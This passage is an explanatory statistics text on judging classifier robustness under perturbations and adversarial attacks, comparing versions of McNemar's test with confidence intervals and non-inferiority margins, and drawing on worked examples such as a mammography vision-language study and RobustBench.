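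| Version | Mean false-alarm rate | Highest false-alarm rate | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | 4.3% | 5.4% | 42 |
| Continuity-corrected | 1.9% | 3.6% | 50 |
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% | 49 |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | 43 |
| Exact unconditional | 3.7% | 4.95% | 43 |

The exact unconditional test in the last row considers every table that the full set of pairs could have produced, not only those with the observed number of changed items. It uses the rate of change that makes the p-value largest. The test performs well but takes much more computation, and in 2013 only one commercial program offered it.

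Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever reporting the exact conditional test (the "exact" row) or the continuity-corrected test. They recommend the mid-p test for general use, and the asymptotic test for anyone who can accept false-alarm rates slightly above 5%. The asymptotic test's false-alarm rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios. It did so more often with 65 to 100 pairs (52% of scenarios) than with 10 to 30 pairs (4%), although textbooks usually recommend this test for large samples and the exact test for small ones.

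As they acknowledge, their mean rates are probably lower than in a typical experiment, because many of their scenarios have success rates close to 0% or 100%, where changes are rare. Their largest sample was 100 pairs, while a robustness experiment often has thousands of inputs. The results still apply to large test sets with few changes, because the calculation uses only the changed items. With hundreds of changes, all the versions nearly agree.

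The mid-p test is the best default for a robustness experiment. The asymptotic test is convenient for checking published counts by hand, but it is unreliable when only a few items change. For example, four broken items and none repaired give *z* = 2 and p = 0.046, although four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight. The mid-p test does not guarantee that the false-alarm rate never exceeds the chosen level. Someone who needs that guarantee can use the exact test, which requires roughly 15% more pairs.

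The plan should name the version of the test before the run, because it is easy to try all four on a borderline result and report the smallest p-value. It also helps to check which version the software uses. The *mcnemar* function in mlxtend, a Python library of machine learning tools, applies the continuity correction by default, and its documentation recommends the exact test when fewer than 25 items changed. Fagerland and colleagues reject both versions. The function has no mid-p option, but a user can get the mid-p value from any program that calculates binomial probabilities, by subtracting the probability of the observed count from the exact p-value.

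### How large the increase is

The p-value does not measure the loss of accuracy, so the experimenter should also report the error increase, (*b* − *c*) / *n*, with a confidence interval. The simplest interval uses this standard error:

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

In the example, the standard error is √(45 − 0.625) / 1,000, or 0.67 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the 2.5-point estimate, from about 1.2 to 3.8 points.

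Adding the variances of the two error rates and subtracting a term for their correlation gives the same standard error, as in *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values*. Here the correlation between being wrong on the clean input and being wrong on the perturbed input is 0.68, and the subtraction removes two-thirds of the variance. Ignoring the correlation would give an interval of 0.2 to 4.8 points, about 74% wider than the correct one.

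Ignoring the pairing has a larger effect when the members of each pair are more alike. *Comparing paired vs non-paired statistical methods of analyses* reports simulations of medical studies that match each treated patient with a similar untreated one. Confidence intervals that ignored the matching were only about 5% to 17% longer than paired ones, and they contained the true difference 96% to 98% of the time instead of 95%. Pairing matters more for a clean image and its perturbed copy, which have more in common than two similar patients.

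The simple interval, called a Wald interval, has a poor reputation when few outcomes change. If the perturbation changes none, the interval's width is zero, which would mean that 1,000 images were enough to prove the perturbation has no effect on the error rate. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* reports that an interval devised by Tango was among the best in a comparison by Wenzel and Zapf. Tango's interval contains every value of the error increase that a test of the same kind as McNemar's would not reject. It excludes zero exactly when the asymptotic McNemar test is significant at the 0.05 level, so the two can't contradict each other.

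| Broken | Repaired | Wald interval (points) | Tango interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 10 | 1.2 to 3.8 | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 to 0.94 | 0.12 to 1.17 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0 | −0.4 to 0.4 |

All three rows assume 1,000 images. The two methods give similar results in the running example but differ more when few outcomes change. With five broken images, the Wald interval excludes an increase of 1 point, even though the data are consistent with one.

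### Other tests people use on the same data

**Tests for two separate samples.** The most common mistake in practice is to compare 60 errors out of 1,000 with 85 errors out of 1,000 as if they came from different images. The usual two-proportion test then gives *z* = 2.16 and p = 0.03, while the paired test gives *z* = 3.73 and p = 0.0002. Both tests divide the difference of 25 errors by an estimate of chance variation, but they estimate that variation differently. The two-proportion test uses all 145 errors from the two runs, which gives a standard error of 11.6 images. But 100 of those errors come from 50 images that were wrong both times, and these images give no information about the perturbation. The paired test uses only the 45 images whose result changed, which gives a standard error of √45, or about 6.7 images.

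The two-proportion test also fails to distinguish the three tables shown earlier. Each has 60 clean errors and 85 perturbed ones, so the test gives p = 0.03 for all of them. McNemar's test gives a p-value below one in a million for 25 broken images and none repaired, 0.0002 for 35 and 10, and 0.04 for 85 and 60. In that last table no image was wrong both times, so the errors in the two runs overlap less than they would by chance, and the two-proportion test finds a difference slightly too often (*z* = 2.16, against 2.08 for McNemar's test).

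If the experimenter used separate images for the two runs, a two-proportion test or Fisher's exact test is the right choice. Fisher's test gives the probability that a random division of the 145 errors between the two runs would be at least as uneven as 60 and 85, which here is about 0.04. Like the exact McNemar test, it is overcautious, but Fagerland and colleagues report that its mid-p version has excellent power and rarely gives too many false alarms.

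For a paired t-test, each image scores +1 if only its perturbed version is misclassified, −1 if only its clean version is, and 0 otherwise. The mean score is the error increase, 0.025, and the test checks whether it differs from zero. The scores are far from normally distributed, but with 1,000 images their mean is close enough to normal. The result is *t* = 3.75, compared with *z* = 3.73 from McNemar's test. They differ slightly because McNemar's test calculates the variance as if the true increase were zero, while the t-test calculates it around the observed increase. For a large test set, either test works well in practice. With only a few changed images, the t-test has the same weakness as the Wald interval, and the mid-p test is safer.

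**Wilcoxon's signed-rank test.** This test ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive ones with those of the negative ones. Images with a difference of zero drop out, and the other 45 differences all have a size of 1, so they share the average rank, 23. The positive ranks add up to 35 × 23 and the negative ranks to 10 × 23. As long as the software corrects for ties, the 23 cancels out of the test statistic, which leaves (35 − 10) / √45 again. Wilcoxon's test is valid for right-or-wrong outcomes, but it is equivalent to McNemar's test and takes more steps.

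**Error counts per batch or per class.** Some experimenters divide the test set into groups, such as ten groups of 100 images, count the clean and perturbed errors in each, and run a paired t-test on the ten pairs of counts. If the groups are random, this discards information for no gain, because the test estimates the chance variation from ten numbers instead of 1,000, and *t* has to reach 2.26 instead of 1.96 to be significant.

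If the groups are classes, the t-test tests a different hypothesis from McNemar's test. Suppose the 1,000 images come from ten classes of 100 images each. In one class, the perturbation breaks 26 images and repairs 1. In each of the other nine, it breaks one and repairs one. The totals are still 35 broken and 10 repaired, so McNemar's test gives p of about 0.0002. The ten per-class differences are 25 and nine zeros, and a t-test on them gives *t* = 1.0 and p = 0.34.

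Both results are correct. The perturbation almost certainly raises the error rate on images drawn from these ten classes in these proportions. But there is no reason to expect it to do harm in an eleventh class, because it did none in nine of the ten. If it had instead caused two or three more errors in every class, *t* would have been 15. A test on individual images supports conclusions about images like those in the test set. Conclusions about new classes, hospitals or cameras require a test that treats those as the sample and includes a decent number of them.

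### Dietterich's comparison of five tests

In his 1998 comparison, Dietterich was studying a harder question than the one in a robustness experiment, namely which of two learning algorithms will produce the more accurate classifier from a small set of data. These are the five tests:

| Test | Procedure | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test | Train each algorithm once and compare their errors on one test set | Acceptable |
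| Two-proportion test | As above, but ignore the pairing | Too many in simulations |
| Resampled t-test | Split the data at random many times, then run a t-test on the differences | Far too many |
| Ten-fold cross-validated t-test | Split the data into ten parts and test on each part in turn after training on the other nine | Up to twice the target rate |
| 5×2 cross-validation test | Halve the data at random five times, training on each half and testing on the other | Acceptable |

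The resampled t-test was the most popular of these in machine learning at the time, and Dietterich concluded that nobody should ever use it. In his simulation, algorithm A made more errors on one half of the inputs and algorithm B made more on the other half, and their overall error rates were equal. A random sample will usually contain slightly too many inputs from one half, which makes one algorithm look better. Every split of that sample has the same imbalance, but the t-test treats each split as new evidence. The more splits he made, the more often the test found a difference that did not exist.

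The same mistake is possible in robustness testing. Suppose a harmless perturbation happens to introduce errors on 25 of 1,000 images and correct errors on 20. McNemar's test gives *z* = 0.75 and p = 0.46, so it correctly detects no effect. But if an experimenter draws 100 random subsets of 300 images from the same 1,000 and runs a t-test on the 100 differences, *t* will be around 5. The subsets add no information to the original 1,000 images, yet drawing more of them would make *t* arbitrarily large.

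The cross-validated t-test had the highest power of the five tests, so Dietterich considers it suitable when missing a real difference would be worse than a false alarm. The 5×2 test was slightly more powerful than McNemar's but took about ten times as much computation. McNemar's test never exceeded the target false-alarm rate in his experiments, probably in part because he used the continuity-corrected version, which Fagerland and colleagues later found to be very conservative.

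He presents his conclusions as tentative because his experiments with real learning algorithms covered only two algorithms and three data sets. In those experiments, none of the tests could detect much with small samples. On a letter recognition task, the tests detected a difference of at least ten percentage points only about a third of the time.

His main reservation about McNemar's test was that it ignores variation in training. The same algorithm produces a different classifier when it learns from different data or starts from a different random state, and testing only one of these classifiers doesn't show how much they differ. This variation matters for a claim about a method, such as "training on noisy images makes networks more resistant to noise", but not for a claim about one finished classifier, such as the one inside a particular blood cell sorter. To support a claim about a method,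 the experimenter has to train several networks with it and several without it.

### Imbalance and instability

McNemar's test can only detect a difference between *b* and *c*, so it can't detect that a classifier changes its answers often if the changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancel. The counts in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* show how much the number of changed answers can differ from the difference between *b* and *c*.

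The study gave four models a breast X-ray and a multiple-choice question about it. MedGemma and Lingshu had medical training, while Qwen2-VL and InternVL3 were general-purpose. One task was to rate breast density on a four-step scale. The other was to choose a BI-RADS category, the standard code from 0 to 6 that radiologists use to record how suspicious an X-ray looks. The researchers reworded the questions, for example by replacing "mammogram" with "image". In a separate run, they shuffled the answer options and added filler options such as "Not Assessable". The models always gave their most probable output, so repeating a question unchanged should give the same answer.

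The researchers applied the exact McNemar test to each of the 16 combinations of model, task and change. The table below shows six of them, with *z* and p calculated from the published counts by the asymptotic formula. A positive *z* means that the model made more errors after the change.

| Model and task | Change | Broken | Repaired | Accuracy (points) | *z* | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, BI-RADS | Options | 1,685 | 431 | −24.8 | 27.3 | Below 0.0001 |
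| InternVL, BI-RADS | Options | 81 | 701 | +13.4 | −22.2 | Below 0.0001 |
| Qwen, density | Question | 156 | 235 | +1.8 | −4.0 | Below 0.0001 |
| Qwen, BI-RADS | Options | 103 | 68 | −0.8 | 2.7 | 0.007 |
| InternVL, density | Options | 813 | 763 | −1.0 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| InternVL, BI-RADS | Question | 88 | 89 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

For MedGemma on the BI-RADS task, shuffling the options made 1,685 correct answers wrong and 431 wrong answers correct. Dividing the difference of 1,254 by 46, the square root of the 2,116 changes, gives a *z* of 27.3, which is too large to plausibly attribute to chance. But the shuffled questions also had extra options, so we can't tell from the counts how much of the 24.8-point drop in accuracy came from the new order and how much from the longer list.

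Rewording the density question made Qwen significantly more accurate, breaking 156 answers and repairing 235. A one-sided test for harm would have missed this change, so a two-sided test is better when a perturbation can help. The gain doesn't show that the new wording helped Qwen read the X-rays, because its accuracy rose only from 32.4% to 34.2%, and always choosing the most common density category would have scored about 43%. Similarly, shuffling the options raised InternVL's accuracy on BI-RADS from 7.7% to 21.0%, but always choosing the most common category would have scored 59%. Its guesses most likely moved to options that happened to be right more often.

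InternVL's density answers give the clearest case of instability that the test does not detect. Shuffling the options turned 813 right answers wrong and 763 wrong answers right. Dividing the difference of 50 by √1,576, which is about 40, gives a *z* of 1.3, which is not significant. But those 1,576 changes affected roughly three in every ten answers. Shuffling therefore has no detectable effect on how many questions the model gets right, but it strongly affects which ones.

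Rewording the BI-RADS question broke 88 of the same model's answers and repaired 89, which was also not significant. The p-values don't show that this result comes from 177 changes and the other from nearly nine times as many.

Even *b* + *c* can miss most of the instability, because it doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another. Qwen's answers to the BI-RADS questions changed in 99% of cases when the researchers shuffled the options, mostly because the model switched to "None of the above" or one of the new filler options. Only 171 answers changed between right and wrong. The model was right about 2% of the time before the shuffle and less often afterwards, so there were hardly any correct answers that could become wrong.

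If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, one changed answer shows that the perturbation can matter, and no significance test is needed. It is more useful to estimate how often answers change, with a confidence interval. In the running example, the perturbation changed whether the classifier was right on 45 of 1,000 images, or 4.5%, with a 95% interval of about 3.4% to 6.0%. The share of images whose predicted class changed would be at least as large, and an experimenter who logged the predicted classes can count it directly.

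If none of the perturbations affected accuracy, 16 tests at the 0.05 level would still produce nearly one significant result on average, so a result such as p = 0.03 in a table like this would need a correction for the number of tests. In the mammography study, 11 of the 16 combinations were significant, and the perturbation improved accuracy in two of those 11. Most of the significant results would easily remain so after the correction.

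## When the attack can only add errors

In a worst-case evaluation, the attacker may alter an input by any amount up to the budget or leave it unchanged. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define the allowed set as every valid input within distance ε of the original, which includes the original itself. An input that the classifier gets wrong when clean therefore already counts as a failure in the worst-case evaluation.

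The definition of robust accuracy has the same consequence. In *RobustBench*, a public ranking of classifiers under attack, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues define it as the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation. An input that the classifier gets wrong when clean counts as an error even if the classifier labels some altered copy correctly. No input can go from wrong to right, so *c*, the number of repaired items, is zero by construction.

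To ensure that the attack can only add errors, the usual procedure attacks only the inputs that the classifier gets right when clean and counts the others as errors. RobustBench runs four attacks in turn, each on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break, so the number still classified correctly can never rise.

Suppose a classifier labels 500 of 625 test images correctly, and an attack then breaks 215 of the 500.

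| | Right under attack | Wrong under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right when clean** | 285 | 215 (broken) | 500 |
| **Wrong when clean** | 0 | 125 | 125 |
| **Total** | 285 | 340 | 625 |

Because *c* is known, the two accuracies are enough to calculate *b*, which is not possible with a random perturbation. One CIFAR-10 classifier that Croce and Hein tested had an accuracy of 87.03% on the 10,000 clean test images and 49.25% under attack with a budget of 8/255. The attack therefore caused 8,703 − 4,925 = 3,778 new errors, a flip rate of 43.4%.

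### Why the test is almost always significant

When *c* is zero, the exact two-sided p-value for McNemar's test is twice the probability that *b* tosses of a fair coin all come up heads, which is 2 × (1/2)ᵇ = 2¹⁻ᵇ. The mid-p value is half of that. The asymptotic test gives *z* = *b* / √*b* = √*b*.

| Broken items | Exact p | Mid-p | Asymptotic p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
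| 5 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.014 |

At the 0.05 level, the asymptotic test needs at least four broken inputs to reach significance, the mid-p test five and the exact test six. The size of the test set still doesn't affect the p-value, so six broken inputs give an exact p-value of 0.031 whether the set has 100 inputs or 10,000.

Almost any attack will break six images if the experiment is large enough. If an attack can break just 1% of the images that a classifier gets right, a test on 1,000 of them will find at least six broken ones about 93% of the time. In Croce and Hein's comparison, one of the most robust classifiers, trained on handwritten digits, fell only from 98.38% to 93.96% accuracy. That is 442 broken digits out of 10,000, which gives a *z* of 21. In the example of 625 images, the exact p-value has 64 zeros after the decimal point. These p-values are not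 useful for judging how robust the two classifiers are.

### What the null hypothesis means here

The null hypothesis of McNemar's test is a deeper problem than the small p-values. Under it, breaking and repairing are equally probable, so when repairing is impossible, the null hypothesis can be true only if breaking is impossible too.

Under the null hypothesis, therefore, the attack can't break any input in the population, so a single broken image refutes it without any calculation. The formula 2^(1 − *b*) gives the probability of a result under the binomial model, which assumes that each changed item was equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. That model can't apply here because every changed item must go from right to wrong.

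If the attack breaks only five images, the exact test gives p = 0.063. An experimenter might then report that the attack had no significant effect, even though those five images prove that it had an effect.

The test never raises a false alarm here, because an attack that can't break any input leaves *b* at zero. But hardly anyone believes before the run that a classifier has no breakable inputs, so it is more useful to estimate how many inputs the attack breaks, or to test whether that number is above or below a limit that matters.

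### Reporting the flip rate and robust accuracy

Because items can change in only one direction, each result is a single proportion. The flip rate is 215 out of 500, or 43%, and robust accuracy is 285 out of 625, or 45.6%. Each needs a confidence interval. A good default is the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate that a *z* test would not reject. For an observed proportion *p* among *n* items, its ends are:

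(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96 for 95%

For the flip rate, *p* is 0.43 and *n* is 500. The centre is 43.1% and the half-width is 4.3 points, so the interval runs from 38.7% to 47.4%. For robust accuracy, *n* is 625 and the interval runs from 41.7% to 49.5%.

The main alternative is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve. For the flip rate, it runs from 38.6% to 47.5%, almost the same as the normal interval. *MCPA* (2019) compared several intervals for estimating how often a program has some property and found that only Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least the stated coverage for every true rate. This guarantee makes the interval slightly too wide on average.

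Wilson intervals can miss the true rate more often than they should, but they usually do well at this sample size. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which proposes a way to audit outsourced model training, computed Wilson intervals from 500 trials each for 1,134 probabilities that it could also calculate exactly. The intervals contained the exact value in 1,118 cases, or 98.6%.

The Wald interval is a poor choice when few items change, as it is for the error increase. *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (2008) warns that for rare events its coverage can be well below the stated level even with a very large sample. If the attack broke none of the 500 images, the Clopper–Pearson interval would run from 0 to 0.7%.

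Many experimenters go through a shuffled test set until they have 500 images that the classifier labels correctly, and attack only those. They should also record how many images they went through, which was 625 here. Without that number, a reader can't calculate clean accuracy (500/625 = 0.80) or robust accuracy, which is clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the flip rate (0.80 × 0.57 = 0.456).

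Neither interval allows for perturbations that the attack missed.

### Testing against a fixed threshold

An experimenter who needs a yes-or-no answer can test the proportion against a threshold. Suppose a buyer requires, before the run, a robust accuracy of at least 40%. The null hypothesis is that the classifier falls short, and the hardest case to rule out is a true value of exactly 40%. In that case, 250 of the 625 images would survive the attack on average, with a standard deviation of √(625 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 12.2. In the experiment, 285 survived. The exact binomial probability of 285 or more is about 0.003, so the data support the claim that the classifier meets the requirement, at least against this attack.

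If the buyer had required 45%, the observed 45.6% would not have been enough, because a classifier with a true value of 45% would do at least this well about 40% of the time.

A one-sided confidence limit gives the test result for every threshold at once. The lower 95% limit for robust accuracy is 42.3%, so the classifier passes any threshold up to that value and fails any above it. Similar limits are used in randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes Clopper–Pearson as the standard choice there. It also gives a version that adds a random draw to achieve exactly the stated coverage. The ordinary version is preferable for a published robustness figure because two people analysing the same counts will get the same limit.

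The threshold has to come from outside the data, because anyone who has seen the 45.6% can always pick a threshold, such as 42%, that gives a significant result. If the threshold is another classifier's score on the same images, it is also an estimate, and the two classifiers need a paired comparison.

Missed perturbations can lead to a false claim that the classifier is at least 40% robust, but not to a false claim that the attack breaks more than a third of correctly labelled images, because each broken image is a demonstrated failure. With 215 of 500 images broken, the p-value for the second claim is well below 0.001.

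### Attacks that can repair items

The argument for *c* = 0 holds only if the evaluation counts the clean input as one of the attacker's options. Several common procedures don't do this.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a one-step attack. It calculates which direction of change in each pixel would increase the classifier's error score, then moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction. It doesn't check whether the classifier does worse on the result than on the original. The error score may curve, so the step can overshoot and produce an input the classifier does better on.

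An attack can correct many of a network's errors. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet network on FGSM images and then tested it on the 50,000 validation images. Its accuracy was 76.6% on the clean images and 88.7% on the same images attacked by FGSM with a budget of 8/255. The network classified 6,050 more images correctly under attack, so FGSM must have corrected at least 6,050 of its 11,700 errors on clean images, and more if it also caused new errors.

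Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to choose its direction, and the change it makes is simple enough for the network to learn to recognise, so the altered image contains a clue to the right answer. They found that the effect disappeared with attacks that did not need the true label or that took many small steps, and they recommend replacing the true label with the classifier's own prediction. This may not always be enough, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect without true labels and argues that it can occur in any network trained on one-step attacks.

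**Transferred attacks.** An attacker who can't see inside a classifier may build perturbations against another network and hope they also fool the target. Because the attack is built without using the target, it can also correct some of the target's errors. Kurakin and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images with two networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points. One multi-step attack fooled the network it was built on almost every time. The other network mislabelled 32% of the altered images, but networks of this design mislabel about 22% of clean images. The transferred attack therefore added roughly ten points of error, and the error rates don't show how many new mistakes it caused or how many existing ones it corrected.

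They also report a transfer rate of 13% for the same pair, meaning that the second network mislabelled 13% of the images that the first got right when clean and wrong under attack. This is not the second network's flip rate, because they did not remove the images that the second network already got wrong.

Randomised defences are classifiers that add random noise to their inputs or internal calculations, so the same image can get a different label on each run. An image that was wrong in the clean run may be right in the attacked run by chance. Croce and Hein therefore ran such classifiers five times, and the clean accuracy of one had a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. RobustBench excludes these classifiers, partly because robust accuracy is defined differently when the label can change between runs.

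*Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026) compared how well the same language models solved 164 programming problems with and without an attack on the group of AI agents doing the work. The agents attempted each problem afresh under attack, so some failures could become successes, which the study counted as "accidentally fixed". McNemar's test is appropriate for this comparison.

An experimenter can turn any attack on a fixed classifier into a worst-case evaluation by counting an image as robust only if the classifier gets both the clean and attacked versions right. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend scoring each input by the most successful of all the attacks tried on it, and "no change" can be one of those attacks. This scoring is right for claims about the worst an attacker could do. To measure what one particular procedure does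 to accuracy, the experimenter should keep the images that the classifier gets right only after the procedure, and use McNemar's test.

### Telling the cases apart in a published paper

Papers seldom state whether *c* could exceed zero, but the method section usually gives enough information to work it out.

| What the paper describes | Can *c* exceed zero? | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks run only on inputs that were right when clean, with the others counted as errors | No | Flip rate or robust accuracy, with an interval |
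| Accuracy on the output of a one-step or transferred attack, for all inputs | Yes | *b* and *c*, with McNemar's test |
| A classifier with a random component | Yes | Results from repeated runs |
| Average accuracy under noise, blur or compression, for all inputs | Yes | *b* and *c*, with McNemar's test |

If accuracy under attack is higher than clean accuracy at even one budget, the attack must have corrected some of the classifier's errors. If accuracy rises as the budget grows, the reported accuracy is not a true worst case, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. In Kurakin and colleagues' study, for example, a one-step attack left an ordinary network with an accuracy of 27.2% at a budget of 8/255 and 29.5% at 16/255.

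Readers should also check whether the experimenter tested only inputs that the classifier got right when clean. Random noise can then only add errors, so the result of McNemar's test is as automatic for noise as it is for an attack. Readers should also check how the paper defines a successful attack. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers count any change of label as a success, whether or not the original label was correct. Under that definition, an image that goes from wrong to right counts as a success, so the reported success rate is not a flip rate.

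## Showing that the loss of accuracy is small

Researchers who claim robustness usually mean that a perturbation does little harm. A non-significant result from McNemar's test can't establish this, because a small experiment can easily miss real harm.

Suppose random noise breaks 3% of a classifier's inputs and repairs none. On 100 inputs, the exact test reaches significance only if at least six inputs break, which happens in about 8% of experiments. An experimenter who treats a non-significant result as proof of robustness will therefore call this classifier robust about 92% of the time. With 1,000 inputs, the test would almost always detect the loss, so this mistake is more likely when fewer inputs are tested.

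Medical researchers have made this mistake too. *Equivalence test and confidence interval for the difference in proportions* (Tango, 1998) describes a trial in which 44 patients tried two ways of disinfecting contact lenses. Heat worked for all 44 and a chemical method for 43. The one-sided p-value was 0.5, and the trial's report concluded that the methods were equivalent. But one failure against none gives p = 0.5 in a trial of any size, even one with ten patients.

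### Testing against a margin

A non-inferiority test reverses the hypotheses. The experimenter first chooses a margin Δ, the largest error increase they are willing to call small. The null hypothesis is that the true error increase is at least Δ, so rejecting it supports the claim that the increase is smaller than Δ. The name comes from drug trials, where a company may want to show that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than an acceptable amount.

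The simplest test uses the standard error given earlier for the increase in error. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the observed increase plus 1.645 standard errors. If the bound is below Δ, the test rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level.

For example, suppose that compressing 1,000 images causes 12 new errors and corrects 8 old ones. The error increase is 0.4 points, and the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.50. The standard error is √(20 − 0.016) / 1,000, or 0.447 points, so the upper bound is 0.4 + 1.645 × 0.447, or about 1.1 points. The data therefore support the claim that the loss is below 2 points, but not that it is below 1 point. This doesn't show that the loss is 1 point or more, and a larger experiment might show that it is below 1 point.

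Some fields require stronger evidence. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) uses a two-sided 95% interval, which limits the probability of a false claim of non-inferiority to at most 2.5%. In the example, the upper end of that interval is 1.3 points. The experimenter should choose both the confidence level and the margin before the run.

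An equivalence test checks whether the error rate has changed by less than Δ in either direction. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), tests one null hypothesis that the error increase is at least Δ and another that it is at most −Δ. The experimenter claims equivalence only if both tests reject at the 0.05 level. Running two tests requires no correction, because at most one of the null hypotheses can be true and a false claim of equivalence requires rejecting that one. This is the same as checking whether the two-sided 90% interval for the error increase lies between −Δ and Δ. Here that interval runs from −0.3 to 1.1 points, so the error rates are equivalent for Δ = 2 points.

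For most robustness claims, non-inferiority is enough. Equivalence is appropriate when an unexpected gain in accuracy would also be a problem, for example when a laboratory wants to replace its original test images with compressed copies and still get comparable scores.

Both tests assess the net change in accuracy, so InternVL would have passed an equivalence test with a 3-point margin on the breast density questions described earlier, even though its answers were unstable. Someone who also wants to claim that a classifier's answers are stable should set a separate limit on how many may change.

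### Tango's score test

The simple method estimates the standard error from the observed numbers of broken and repaired items. This can understate the uncertainty, because under the null hypothesis the true loss is at least Δ, and a loss that large would usually come with more broken items than the experimenter saw.

Tango instead asks which breaking and repairing rates fit the data best if the true error increase is exactly Δ. If *q* is the breaking rate, the repairing rate must then be *q* − Δ, and *q* is the larger solution of

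2*n*·*q*² − (*b* + *c* + (2*n* + *b* − *c*)Δ)·*q* + *b*·Δ(1 + Δ) = 0

The test statistic is

*z* = (*n*Δ − (*b* − *c*)) / √(*n*(2*q* − Δ − Δ²))

and a value above 1.645 rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. If Δ is zero, the formula reduces to McNemar's test, apart from the sign.

In the example, the observed breaking and repairing rates were 1.2% and 0.8%. The rates that best fit the data while differing by the 2-point margin are 2.5% and 0.5%, and using them raises the standard error from 4.5 images to 5.5.

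| | Simple normal method | Tango's score method |
|---|---|---|
| Test of a 2-point margin | *z* = 3.6, p = 0.0002 | *z* = 2.9, p = 0.002 |
| Test of a 1-point margin | *z* = 1.3, p = 0.09 | *z* = 1.3, p = 0.10 |
| One-sided 95% upper bound | 1.1 points | 1.2 points |

The choice of method hardly matters with 1,000 images, but it does in small experiments. Tango simulated experiments with 30, 50 or 80 pairs in which the true loss was exactly 10 points, so every claim of a loss below 10 points was false. The score test led to this false claim in 3.6% to 5.3% of experiments, close to the intended 5%, while a test using the simple standard error led to it in 5.1% to 18.7%. The simple test's false-claim rate was highest when repairs were impossible, at 18.7% with 30 pairs and 8.7% with 80. The simple method is therefore a poor choice for testing a perturbation that almost never repairs anything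 on a few dozen inputs.

### Choosing the margin and defending it

The margin, meaning the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, depends on the consequences of the errors, so no formula can supply it. If a mail filter sorts 10,000 messages a day, each percentage point of lost accuracy means 100 more misfiled messages. If the staff can deal with only 50 more, the margin should be half a percentage point.

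The margin should also be reasonable relative to the clean error rate. A 2-point margin may suit a classifier that mislabels 20% of its clean inputs, but for one that mislabels 1%, it would allow the number of errors to triple.

The gains that developers consider important are a useful check on which losses they call negligible. The European Medicines Agency expects a difference that counts as irrelevant to be smaller than any that would count as important. Similarly, a team that would advertise a 1-point gain in accuracy can't reasonably call a 1-point loss negligible.

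Natural variation can also suggest a margin. Fazlija and colleagues based the 0.2-point margin in their study of altered images on how much the average rating of real images varied across groups of participants drawn repeatedly from their first three experiments. For a classifier, one might use the spread in accuracy among copies of the same network trained from different random starting points. Natural variation shows which differences are small enough to be hard to notice, but not whether they are harmless.

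The budget should not determine the margin. An experimenter who can afford only 100 images, and can't hope to meet a margin smaller than 5 points, may be tempted to declare 5 points acceptable. The European Medicines Agency calls this bad practice in clinical trials and advises admitting that the trial can't meet the expected standard. Someone testing a classifier should likewise conclude that 100 images are too few to show that the loss is small.

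A margin chosen in advance can still be too generous. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, describe two trials comparing a new blood thinner, ximelagatran, with the standard drug, warfarin. Both trials met their preset margin of 2 percentage points for the difference in the rate of strokes and similar events. But advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judged the margin too generous, and the agency refused approval, partly because of concerns about liver damage. Campbell and Gustafson recommend that someone with no stake in the result set the margin. In a robustness experiment, that could be the team that will use the classifier.

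### What goes wrong when the margin comes afterwards

An experimenter who chooses the margin after seeing the upper bound on the loss of accuracy can always set it just above the bound, so the test can't fail and its result is uninformative. They could announce a margin of 1.5 points after seeing a bound of 1.1, or 5 points after seeing a bound of 4.2. Campbell and Gustafson show that the rate of false claims rises from the intended 5% when the margin is independent of the data to 100% when the data determine it.

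They argue that the margin must be independent of the data, and that setting it in advance is one way to guarantee this. In a trial of an inhaled insulin, the company had not set a non-inferiority margin, but the FDA reviewer applied the 0.4-point margin already standard for insulins. The upper limit of the difference in the blood sugar measure was 0.3 points, so the agency accepted non-inferiority. Robustness testing has few such standards, so a margin proposed after the run will rarely be as convincing.

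Tightening the margin after seeing the results also causes a problem, even though it looks safer than loosening it. Suppose an experimenter plans a 5-point margin, finds an upper bound of 1.1 points on the loss of accuracy, and announces that the classifier meets a margin of 1.1 points. If they repeat the experiment with new inputs, the second bound is as likely to be above the first as below it, so they will confirm the claim only about half the time.

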